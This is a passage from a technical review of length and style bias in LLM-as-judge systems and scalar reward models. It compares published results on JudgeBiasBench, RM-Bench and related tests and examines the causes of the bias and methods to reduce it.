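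*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) uses rewriting in both directions as a pass-or-fail test. It adds a feature to the lower-scoring answer, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and accepts the feature as an explanation only if the first reward rises and the second falls. General polish can't pass this test, because it would raise both rewards. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for FsfairX's scores, 45.6% passed the part that adds the feature, but only 35.6% passed both parts. But the test can reject a real effect if it is small. In the table above, shortening the long answer raises its reward from 2.3 to 3.0, so length would fail despite its true effect of 0.3.

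He and colleagues also object that broad features chosen in advance can hide what a model responds to. A reward model that appears to favour length may instead favour worked examples or a closing summary, and a response rewritten to be "longer" could contain either.

### Judges that output only a verdict

Many generative judges give only a verdict, so there is no reward to correlate with length. Researchers can have the judge compare every pair of answers to a prompt and use each answer's share of wins as its score. They can then compute the within-prompt correlation as before.

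Regression needs only verdicts, but it should account for the order of the answers:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × Δ + β₂ × order

Here "order" is +1 if the better answer comes first and −1 if it comes second. If researchers instead define P as the probability of picking whichever answer comes first, β₀ measures the judge's preference for the first position rather than its accuracy at equal length.

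Reber and colleagues note that their method extends to judges that compare two answers. The judge can compare the long rewrite with the short one, and each should win half the time if length has no effect. It can also compare each rewrite with the same third answer. If the long version wins 62% of the time and the short version 55%, length adds 7 percentage points to the win rate. This second comparison is closer to how people use judges, because the two answers differ in content as well as length.

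A single verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. If the judge's text varies between runs, researchers can repeat the comparison and use the share of wins to estimate P. With a true share of 70%, the standard error is 14 points for ten runs and 5 points for 100. More runs improve the estimate for that pair, but researchers still need a varied set of pairs. With an answer-only judge, they can read the probabilities of A and B directly from the model instead of repeating the comparison. When a judge reasons first, those probabilities depend on the rationale it has just written, so researchers need several complete judgments.

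Each comparison should also be run with the answers in both orders. Suppose a judge picks the longer answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, and either order alone would be misleading. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) collects one verdict per order and counts a pair as a tie if the two disagree. Counting a tie as half a win for each answer keeps the pair in the analysis. Dropping such pairs would remove many of the close decisions, where length is most likely to change the verdict.

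Even scalar models sometimes change a verdict when the text stays the same. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same texts in batches of a different size, tiny numerical differences changed 0.2% to 4.3% of the decisions in their stereotype test. In a test where the sentences differed only in a pronoun and the scores were often nearly equal, 2% to 20% changed.

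## Do generative judges depend on length less than scalar models on the same tests?

Existing generative judges don't consistently depend on length less than scalar models. On JudgeBiasBench, the scalar models' length scores all fall within the range of the generative judges' scores. In two experiments that used the same base model for the generative judge and the scalar model, the generative judge was less easily misled, but the published scores combine length with other features, such as formatting.

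### Length scores on JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues tested eleven generative judges and seven scalar models on the 291 pairs they had rewritten so that length favours the worse answer. A lower bias sensitivity rate means the rewriting reversed fewer of a judge's correct verdicts.

| Judge | Kind | Bias sensitivity rate for length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative, prompted | 11.2% |
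| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 12.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Generative, prompted | 13.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 15.5% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | Scalar | 21.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Generative, prompted | 22.5% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | Generative, fine-tuned | 23.9% |
| o4-mini | Generative, prompted | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 30.8% |
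| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Generative, prompted | 36.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative, prompted | 41.2% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Generative, fine-tuned | 51.2% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Generative, fine-tuned | 59.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Generative, prompted | 66.0% |
| Auto-J-13B | Generative, fine-tuned | 73.8% |

The generative judges average 39.0% and the scalar models 24.6%, but the scalar models' apparently lower bias depends mostly on which judges Zhou and colleagues chose to include. The generative group includes GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is an old model, and four small models fine-tuned for judging. Without these five, the generative average is 25.8%.

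The scores at the top of the table are too close to rank. If a judge gets about 220 of the 291 original pairs right, a rate of 12.5% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi-K2 and the two Skywork-V2 models may therefore be equally robust, although the Skywork models have 8 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi-K2.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose generative judges resist bias better than specialised ones. This conclusion fits the average results across all the biases they tested better than it fits the results for length. For example, o4-mini's rate is 12.3% on average but 30.5% for length, its worst bias. Length is also the worst bias for DeepSeek-R1, which averages 11.8%.

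Several judges in the table share a base model. Selene, a generative judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, has a rate of 23.9%, while scalar models from the same Llama family range from 15.5% to 38.2%. The gap between the highest and lowest scalar models is larger than the gap between Selene and any of them.

With Qwen3-8B the gap is much larger, at 41.2% for the prompted judge and 12.5% for the Skywork-V2 scalar model. However, the scalar model was trained extensively on preference data, while the prompted judge is an ordinary chat model. Just swapping the order of the answers also reversed 45.8% of the prompted judge's correct verdicts.

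When the wrong answer was longer, Prometheus did no better than random guessing, which has an error rate of about 50%. JudgeLM, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Auto-J had even higher error rates, which suggests that they preferred the longer, worse answers.

The Skywork-V2 models may seem robust partly because they penalise length, which this test can't detect. Fein and colleagues included both models in their mathematics test, where several newer models penalised padded answers.

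A high rate can be misleading too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 has the highest rate of the scalar models, but Lamparth and colleagues found that on ordinary AlpacaEval answers, it gave slightly lower scores to longer answers to the same prompt. Its verdicts on JudgeBiasBench may have changed because shortening the better answer removed content that had raised that answer's score.

### Both kinds trained from Qwen2.5-7B

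Zhou and colleagues also trained their own generative judge and scalar model, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using preference pairs from the same dataset. In the versions compared here, they added no examples designed to reduce bias.

| | Generative judge | Scalar model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original pairs | 73.1% | 77.0% |
| Accuracy on altered pairs | 64.9% | 56.9% |
| Bias sensitivity rate | 20.7% | 33.3% |

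The scalar model was more accurate on the original pairs, but when Zhou and colleagues added misleading features, its accuracy fell by 20.1 points, while the generative judge's fell by 8.2 points.

The generative judge's inconsistency can't explain this result. If the averages in the table hold for a typical bias, each judge corrected about a quarter of its wrong verdicts after the alteration, so the scalar model's additional changes were mostly from right to wrong, as one would expect if the added features misled it.

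The generative judge's bias sensitivity rate is averaged over twelve biases, while the scalar model's is averaged over only nine of them. The other three involve the order of the answers or text placed around them, and Zhou and colleagues don't apply those tests to models that score one answer at a time.

This mismatch can't account for the whole gap. Suppose the generative judge never changed a correct verdict on the three extra tests. Its average over the remaining nine would then be

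(12 × 20.7%) / 9 = 27.6%

This is the highest value the nine-bias average could have, and it is still 5.7 points below the scalar model's rate.

But Zhou and colleagues give no separate length scores for these two trained judges, so the experiment doesn't show which one depends less on length. The average is a poor substitute because it can differ from the length score. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B as a prompted judge had an average rate of 26.9%, but its rate for length was 36.2%.

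The two models also differed in their training, not just in the form of their output. The generative judge first learned to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, and then went through reinforcement learning. The scalar model learned from the preference labels alone, with a hinge loss, which stops pushing two scores apart once the chosen answer leads by a set margin. Some of the generative judge's robustness may have come from GPT-4o's examples.

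On RM-Bench, which sets style against correctness, the same scalar model scored 69.8% and the generative judge 61.8%. The scoring rules favour the scalar model because Zhou and colleagues gave the generative judge credit only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders. If it guessed independently each time, it would score 25%, compared with 50% for a scalar model with random scores.

### Published models on RM-Bench

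The right answer has the more elaborate style in RM-Bench's easy comparisons and the plainer style in its hard ones. The drop in a judge's accuracy from the easy comparisons to the hard ones shows how much length and formatting together affect the judge.

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected RM-Bench scores for many judges and added scores for two generative judges of their own, called BR-RM. The BR-RM judges choose a few criteria and note possible faults, then re-examine the answers with those faults in mind before giving a verdict. The table shows some of the paper's scores alongside those of newer scalar models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

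| Model | Kind | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 91.8% | 44.8% | 47.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Scalar | 81.0% | 56.1% | 24.9 |
| GPT-4o | Generative, prompted | 83.4% | 58.7% | 24.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Generative, prompted | 83.1% | 64.7% | 18.4 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | Generative, trained | 91.7% | 76.1% | 15.6 |
| RRM-32B | Generative, trained | 90.7% | 76.3% | 14.4 |
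| EvalPlanner-Llama-3.3-70B | Generative, trained | 81.1% | 84.3% | −3.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 91.9% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 97.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | Scalar | 97.6% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that scalar models plateau on tasks that need reasoning. None of the scalar models they list scored above 56.1% on the hard comparisons, while ten of the eleven judges in their "reasoning" category and both BR-RM judges did. But the list leaves out the Skywork-V2 models, the best of which scored 93.5% on the hard comparisons, higher than any generative judge on the list.

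Later work still compares new generative judges with old scalar models. *RightDiff* (2026), from November, evaluates SteerLM, Eurus, InternLM2 and ArmoRM as its scalar models, all of which were already in Jiao and colleagues' list. A generative judge can beat all four without being better than the best scalar models.

Scalar models also differ greatly from one another. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, tested several 13-billion-parameter scalar models from the Tulu 2.5 family, trained on different preference datasets. The models scored between 15.5% and 49.7% on the hard comparisons. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter scalar model trained on an earlier Skywork dataset scored 42.4%, less than half the score of the best Skywork-V2 model.

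A ten-point gap between judges from different papers is weak evidence that one is more robust, because scores for the same model can differ by that much between papers. Jiao and colleagues list a score of 45.1% on the hard comparisons for InternLM2-7B-Reward, but Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report 58.3% in *BiasReducer*. For RM-Mistral-7B, the two papers give 34.9% and 44.6%. Differences in how the teams ran or averaged the test may explain this.

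Liu, Miao and colleagues also used Arena-StyleConflict, a test built from people's votes on real chatbot answers. The small Skywork-V2 model built on Qwen3-1.7B scored 60.0% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons but only 22.9% on Arena-StyleConflict. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored about the same on the hard comparisons, at 58.3%, but got 50.7% on Arena-StyleConflict. Models that resist the influence of style on RM-Bench evidently don't always resist it in ordinary conversations. The study included no generative judges, so it doesn't show whether they would do better.

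### A controlled comparison on RM-Bench

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison of the two kinds of model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. They trained a scalar model and a generative judge from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 43,201 examples, each with a prompt and two to eight ranked answers.

The scalar model was trained with an extension of the Bradley-Terry loss to rankings of more than two answers. The generative judge wrote criteria, assessed each answer and scored it from 0 to 10. It was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when the order of its scores matched the labels.

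| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Drop from easy to hard (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 86.7% | 78.7% | 61.6% | 25.1 |
| Generative judge before training | 86.9% | 79.7% | 66.7% | 20.2 |
| Generative judge after training | 86.2% | 81.9% | 75.9% | 10.3 |

The trained judges did about equally well on the easy comparisons, but the generative judge scored 14.3 points higher on the hard ones. This is good evidence that the scalar model relied more on style, but weaker evidence that it relied more on length, as the scores by subject show.

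| Subject | Scalar model | Trained generative judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 71.9% | 75.0% | +3.1 |
| Mathematics | 71.1% | 90.9% | +19.8 |
| Code | 65.0% | 66.4% | +1.4 |
| Safety | 94.8% | 93.1% | −1.7 |

Nearly all of the generative judge's overall lead comes from mathematics, where RM-Bench's detailed wrong answers are on average only 1.6 times as long as its concise right ones. This is probably because the generative judge could check the working, while the scalar model couldn't and relied on style. In chat, where lengths differ about tenfold, the generative judge led by only 3.1 points. However, these scores average the easy, normal and hard comparisons, so a loss on easy chat comparisons could be offsetting a larger lead on hard ones.

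The scalar model did better than the generative judge on some tests. On held-out data from the same sources as the training data, its rank correlation with the labelled rankings was 0.673, against 0.588 for the generative judge. On PPE Correctness, a set of difficult questions with checkable answers, it scored 65.8% and the generative judge scored 64.0%. The scalar model in Zhou and colleagues' experiment likewise did better on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones.

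Lee and colleagues had already removed many easy patterns from the training data. They used simple models to predict the labels from surface features of the text, then discarded the 40% of examples whose labels these models predicted most easily. The data also included pairs from OffsetBias, which Park and colleagues had designed to reduce bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show how generative judges and scalar models would compare after training on ordinary data with a strong length skew.

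The generative judge could also compare answers, while the scalar model scored each one separately. Lee and colleagues describe merging the pairs for each prompt into a single list. If they did this for RM-Bench, the generative judge may have received concise, detailed and formatted versions of the same answer together, which would make it easier to identify style as irrelevant. Each result also comes from a single training run.

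Other pairs of models that share a base don't show a consistent winner. On Qwen3-8B, BR-RM scored 76.1% on the hard comparisons and the Skywork-V2 scalar model scored 70.1%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scalar model scored higher. Lee and colleagues list an average RM-Bench score of 92.8% for Skywork-V2's scalar model and 73.4% for the generative judge J1. The training data differ within both pairs.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on length even if the judge doesn't prefer longer answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) divided training answers into four groups by length and trained both kinds of model on each group. The generative judges were more sensitive to the length of the training answers. They tended to do better on long answers after training on longer text, while the scalar models' accuracy hardly changed.

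### Prompted judges differ in direction

Some prompted judges prefer longer answers, while others seem to prefer shorter ones. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of them on 50 pairs, each consisting of an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longer versions, which were meant to elaborate without adding new facts. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. Soumik calculated

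length preference = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share for the shorter answer

A second test used the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, with an equivalent score for the preference for Markdown.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
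| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

A score of −0.12 means Claude chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one. If it rarely called a tie, a difference this small could be chance. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences for longer answers are too large to be chance.

These judges could still tell useful length from padding in clear cases. Soumik cut each of 25 complete answers to about 40% of its length, and each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of the pairs.

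A test that combines length with formatting can be misleading about length bias. Claude leaned slightly towards shorter answers but strongly favoured Markdown, so it could do badly on the two of RM-Bench's three hard comparisons in which the wrong answer has better formatting, without favouring longer answers.

One summary claim in Soumik's paper is still that all five judges preferred the shorter answers, but the corrected results contradict it. The original analysis mixed up the effects of an answer's length and its position, because the longer answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs.

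Two of the judges with a clear length preference in Soumik's test showed almost none in *Reliability without Validity*, where the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B. This is probably because MT-Bench's answers differ in quality, which can decide the verdict, while Soumik's pairs were supposed to be equally good, which left more room for length to matter.

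The same study includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were released in February or March 2026 and are among the newest judges tested for length. Their correlations were between 0.0007 and 0.0032. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.02, so we can't tell from these figures which judge is less biased. Oddly, none of the 21 judges favoured longer answers more, even though longer answers are often better. The study used a single set of judging instructions and no scalar models, so it doesn't show whether the newest generative judges depend on length less than scalar models do.

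### What the comparisons hold equal

None of the comparisons between the two kinds gives them the same base model, training data and computing time while also measuring length separately.

| Comparison | Base model | Training data | Compute per verdict | Separate length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, existing judges | Mostly different | Different | Unequal | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Same | Same preference dataset, plus GPT-4o's reasoning for the generative judge | Unequal | No |
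| Jiao and colleagues, RM-Bench | Mostly different | Different | Unequal | No |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Same | Same | Unequal | No |

Generative judges use much more compute than scalar models. Jiao and colleagues timed several judges on two H100 processors. A 7-billion-parameter scalar model took 0.015 seconds per comparison and a 70-billion-parameter one took 0.25 seconds. Their own 8-billion-parameter generative judge took 9.5 seconds, about 600 times as long as the small scalar model and 38 times as long as the large one.

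A fairer test of what a developer gets for a given cost would allow the scalar model as much computing time as the generative judge. For example, researchers could compare one generative judge with a much larger scalar model, or with the average score of many scalar models trained on different samples of the data. Averaging would reduce errors that vary from model to model, but it wouldn't remove a length bias that all the models learned from the same labels.

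## What causes the difference: the written reasoning, the pretrained knowledge or the training data?

When generative judges resist misleading features better than scalar models, the most likely causes are their written reasoning and their training data. There is weaker evidence that keeping more of their pretrained knowledge also helps. Lee and colleagues gave a scalar model reasoning to read, and it became more robust than a generative judge. Zhou and colleagues changed the training data and nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of judge. Both experiments measure length together with other features, such as formatting.

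### Learning to write a rationale

Ye and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for why rationales protect Con-J from biased labels. They split each judgment into a rationale and a verdict, so the probability of a verdict is a sum over all the rationales the judge might write:

P(verdict | input) = Σ P(verdict | rationale, input) × P(rationale | input)

The input is the question with both answers. Training on whole judgments then gives a loss with two parts:

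loss = −log P(verdict | rationale, input) − log P(rationale | input)

They argue that because the model must learn both the rationale and the verdict, the bias in the labels spreads over both, and less of it acts directly on the verdict. They also expect the rationale to regularise the model by limiting how closely it fits the quirks of its data. A model that has to explain what is wrong with an answer needs to represent more than the answer's length.

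However, spreading a bias over the rationale and the verdict doesn't remove it. Suppose a judge writes a rationale that favours the longer answer 80% of the time, and its verdict follows its rationale 95% of the time. It then picks the longer answer with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so almost all of the bias in the rationales reaches the verdicts.

The regularising effect depends on what the rationales contain. In Con-J's bias experiment the chosen answer is always the correct one, so a rationale that points out a miscalculation teaches the model something the label alone doesn't. But the loss also treats a rationale that praises the extra explanation as a good judgment, even though it teaches the model to favour length.

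The formula also describes imitation, but Con-J learns mainly through DPO. For each judgment, the log-probability relative to the base model is the sum of a rationale part and a verdict part, so training can lower the DPO loss by changing the rationales, with less need to change the verdicts. However, DPO trains the model only to make good rationales more likely relative to bad ones, not to predict them word for word, so the regularising effect may be weaker than the formula implies.

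A small experiment suggests that the content of the rationales matters. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the rationales in Con-J's training data, then trained one judge on 3,181 top-graded judgments and another on 3,181 lower-graded ones. The first judge was 67.6% accurate in mathematics and the second 64.3%. However, the better rationales may have come from clearer problems, and the experiment measured accuracy, not bias.

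### Staying close to the pretrained model

The other explanation from Ye and colleagues treats fine-tuning as a compromise between the new data and the model's starting point:

loss = loss on the preference data + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here θ stands for the model's weights, θ₀ for its weights before training, and λ for how strongly the model is tied to them. The argument rests on these premises:

- Some ideal set of weights encodes human values fully and always judges correctly.
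- The pretrained weights are closer to this ideal than random weights would be.
- Con-J keeps the pretrained model's architecture and still learns by generating text, so it stays tied to its starting point.
- A scalar model has a new, randomly initialised output layer and a different training objective, so the tie is weaker.

It would follow that a scalar model absorbs more from the preference data, including its biases.

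A one-weight version shows what the argument needs. Let w be the weight a judge gives to length, let t be the weight that fits the labels best, and let w₀ be the weight before training. If the loss on the data is (w − t)²/2, the total loss is lowest at

w = (t + λw₀) / (1 + λ)

Suppose biased labels push the judge's length weight towards t = 1, and the pretrained model ignores length, so its weight is w₀ = 0. The judge's weight ends at 0.25 if it is tied strongly to the pretrained model (λ = 3) and at 0.8 if it is tied weakly (λ = 0.25). But if the pretrained model already has a length weight of 0.8, the strongly tied judge ends at 0.85. Staying close to the pretrained model therefore protects against length bias only if that model has little of it.

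The premise about scalar models is also doubtful, because a scalar model inherits all the pretrained weights except those of its small output layer. Con-J without rationales meets the argument's conditions, since it has no new layer and learns by generating text, but its accuracy still depended far more on length than the full Con-J's did.

Ye and colleagues have some direct evidence for this explanation. They took the judges trained with format bias in a third of the pairs and tested them on pairs with the bias reversed. The untrained model was right 85.6% of the time on pairs where Con-J did better than the scalar model, and 49.8% of the time on pairs where Con-J did worse. They conclude that Con-J probably writes rationales in line with what it already preferred.

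If Con-J had always repeated the untrained model's verdicts, these figures would have been 100% and 0%. The untrained model was already right in most of Con-J's wins. In about half of its losses, training had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, so keeping the untrained model's verdicts doesn't explain those losses.

Con-J's wins may also have been on easier pairs. Con-J and the untrained model receive the same kind of prompt and both write out reasons, so an obvious error in one answer would help both choose correctly. An unrelated judge, such as GPT-4o, would be a useful control. If its accuracy also differed by 36 points between the two groups, the difficulty of the pairs would explain the result without any inherited knowledge. The finding also concerns format bias, and the paper gives no such figures for verbosity.

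The experiment by Lee and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the starting point contributes. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, their generative judge led the trained scalar model by 5.1 points before any preference training and by 14.3 points afterwards, so more than half of the final lead came from training. The initial 5.1 points can't all be credited to pretrained knowledge, because the judge also reasons before it scores, even before preference training.

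### The cost of resisting labels

A judge that resists bad labels may also resist good ones. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that this resistance could make it harder to teach a judge values or principles very different from those it started with.

Suppose a company wants brief answers and labels its data accordingly, so the correct weight on length is t = −1. If the pretrained model favours long answers, with w₀ = 0.5, a judge with λ = 3 ends at +0.125 and still favours them. A judge with λ = 0.25 ends at −0.7, much closer to the correct weight. The formula has no term that distinguishes mistaken labels from correct ones that the pretrained model would not predict.

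The results of Lee and colleagues are consistent with such a disadvantage. On safety data, where labels follow particular rules about what a chatbot should refuse, the scalar model's rank correlation with the labels was 0.929 and the trained generative judge's was 0.758. On science and code questions, the scalar model's correlation was 0.600 and the generative judge's was 0.470, slightly down from 0.506 before training. Some of the gap between the two models may come from the judge's written marks, which can easily tie.

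### A scalar model that reads reasoning

If written reasoning makes judges robust, a scalar model should become more robust when it has reasoning to read. Lee and colleagues built such a model, LatentRM, from two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One copy, the generator, writes the same kind of analysis and marks as their generative judge. The other copy has a scalar output layer and reads the question, the answers and the generator's analysis. Just before each written mark, the output layer turns the second copy's internal state into a score.

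The scalar part learns from labelled rankings in the usual way. The generator's reward depends on how much its analysis helps the scalar part:

reward = log P(correct ranking | question, answers, analysis)

Suppose the generator writes two analyses of the same answers. The scalar part gives the correct ranking a probability of 0.9 when given the first analysis and 0.5 when given the second. The rewards are −0.11 and −0.69, which average −0.40. The first reward is 0.29 above the average and the second is 0.29 below, so training makes the first analysis more likely and the second less likely.

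For comparison, the team trained a "multitask" version with the same two parts. They rewarded its generator for written marks that matched the labels, whether or not the analysis helped the scalar part. All the models in the table used the same training data.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Chat average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model without reasoning | 86.7% | 61.6% | 25.1 | 71.9% |
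| Trained generative judge | 86.2% | 75.9% | 10.3 | 75.0% |
| Multitask model | 82.0% | 80.1% | 1.9 | 78.2% |
| LatentRM | 83.5% | 81.3% | 2.2 | 78.5% |

Both scalar models that read reasoning lost only about 2 points on RM-Bench when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. They were more robust to style than the generative judge, even though they have the kind of output layer that causes bias according to the pretrained-knowledge argument. A model with a scalar output layer can evidently resist the influence of style.

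LatentRM also scored 6.6 points higher than the ordinary scalar model in chat, where the answers differ most in length. This fits the idea that reasoning reduces length bias, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The ordinary scalar model scores each answer alone, while LatentRM reads all the answers together and has twice as many weights. The experiment lacks an important control, a scalar model that reads all the answers but no reasoning, which would show how much of the gain comes from comparing answers. In Con-J's main experiment, reading both answers together changed a scalar model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but that test used ordinary pairs.

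Reasoning didn't help on every task. On the part of PPE Correctness that tests whether answers follow instructions, the ordinary scalar model scored 64.1%, LatentRM 55.4% and the generative judge 52.3%.

### Bias-aware training data

Zhou and colleagues tested how far training data alone could reduce bias. They had GPT-4o write additional rejected answers for ordinary preference pairs. These answers looked plausible but contained subtle errors and a misleading feature, such as extra length or an authoritative tone. GPT-4o then checked that the chosen answer was still better. For biases outside the answers, such as presentation order, they altered the prompt instead.

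For the generative judge, the training steps stayed the same, but altered pairs now made up part of the data. The scalar model learned to score the chosen answer above all the rejected ones at once:

loss = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σ e^(s̃/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the score of the chosen answer, s⁻ that of the original rejected answer, and each s̃ that of an added misleading answer. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. With τ = 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 3, the chosen answer's share of the total is 0.24, the original rejected answer's is 0.09 and the misleading answer's is 0.67. Training lowers each rejected score in proportion to its share, so it lowers the misleading answer's score the most.

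The table shows the bias sensitivity rate after ordinary training, after adding the OffsetBias data of Park and colleagues, and after bias-aware training.

| Judge | Ordinary | OffsetBias | Bias-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 20.5% | 10.8% |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 29.6% | 12.2% |
| Scalar, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the scalar model and the generative judge shrank from 12.6 points to 1.4. The scalar model improved by 21.1 points, which is more than the original gap, so training data can matter more than the type of judge. These figures are again averages over different sets of biases, so they don't show how much length bias remained.

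Bias-aware training changed the scalar model's loss function as well as its training data, so the data doesn't account for all of the improvement. The OffsetBias version kept the old loss and improved by only 3.7 points. Training the model on the new answers with the old loss would separate the two effects.

For the generative judge, one altered pair for every four ordinary pairs was enough to bring the rate down to 10.8%. Using equal numbers of each did not lower it further (11.9%), and accuracy on RMB, a general test of preference models, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

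### Overcorrection or easier pairs?

After bias-aware training, both Qwen judges scored higher on the altered pairs than on the originals. The generative judge scored 77.4% versus 72.1%, and the scalar model scored 80.5% versus 75.5%. A misleading feature in the worse answer apparently made the better answer easier to pick.

The bias sensitivity rate lets us estimate how many wrong verdicts became right. On altered pairs, the generative judge lost 10.8% of its correct verdicts, or 7.8 percentage points, which leaves 64.3%. The other 13.1 points of its score on those pairs must come from pairs it originally got wrong. That is about 47% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 26% after ordinary training. For the scalar model, the share rose from 24% to 58%. These figures are rough because they combine averages over different biases.

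This pattern could come from overcorrection, or from the Gemini filter if it left mostly easy pairs in the test. The training data encourage overcorrection because, like the test pairs, they put the extra length in the rejected answer. The judges with ordinary training corrected far fewer verdicts on the same test pairs, but they are a poor control because the added features still biased their verdicts.

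Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by lengthening both answers in each pair, so that length no longer indicates which answer is better. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the altered pairs are probably easier to judge. If it fell back to about 75%, the judge had probably been counting length against the rejected answer.

### Does a larger model help?

Zhou and colleagues applied bias-aware training to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size for both generative judges and scalar models, on original and altered pairs. Larger generative judges were noticeably less sensitive to bias, while the scalar models' sensitivity was low at every size.

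They suggest that the scalar models focus on relative quality because their training objective compares scores. Another possibility is that the models learned to penalize long answers. Even a very small model can detect that an answer is long, but finding the error in it takes more ability. A small scalar model that marks down long answers would therefore look robust on this test without being good at judging quality.

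Since all these models had bias-aware training, the results don't show how model size matters after ordinary training. In *DynaCF*, Liu and colleagues trained ordinary scalar models from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on the same preference data. The 8B model scored 49.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and the 4B model scored 41.3%, while their scores on the easy comparisons were within a point of each other. The 8B model also had a longer input limit and more trainable weights relative to its size, so the gain may not come from size alone.

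### Overcorrection in curated scalar models

The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues measures each model's overcorrection. The table shows how often each scalar model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
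| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa, the older model, rewarded padding, while all four newer models penalised it. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to the curation of the newer models' training data. Results from the three Skywork models support this explanation, because the models share a training method but not a base model and still err in the same direction. However, the team didn't retrain any of the models on uncurated data, and mistakes in the padded solutions could account for part of the penalty.

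The penalty may be limited to some kinds of text. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of tasks, the same four models tended to give longer answers higher scores, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This shows that the models don't mark down every long answer, but it doesn't prove a bias towards length, because longer answers may often be better on that benchmark.

### Removing a length direction

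The correction by Fein and colleagues that removes a length direction from a model's internal state can reduce both the reward and the penalty for padding, without retraining. Let h be the list of numbers that describes this internal state for one answer. The team averaged h over padded correct solutions and over concise ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length 1. The resulting direction, p, is their probe for length. They then removed it from every answer:

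h_new = h − (p · h) p

A simple example model has two internal numbers, a length direction p = (0.6, 0.8), and an output layer that scores an answer as the first number plus half the second. A concise answer with h = (2, 1) scores 2.5. Padding moves it three units along p, to (3.8, 3.4), which scores 5.5. The correction removes the component along p, so both versions become (0.8, −0.6) and score 0.5. It would also remove a penalty for movement along p, so the same method can treat both DeBERTa and the overcorrected models.

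The correction raised Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 from 56.2% to 75.5% on padded solutions and the Qwen3 8B model from 71.0% to 81.4%, with almost no change on concise ones. The Llama-based Skywork model improved by 2.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant. DeBERTa fell to 46.6% on padded solutions and 45.8% on concise ones. Its earlier score on padded solutions had come from length, and without that it couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

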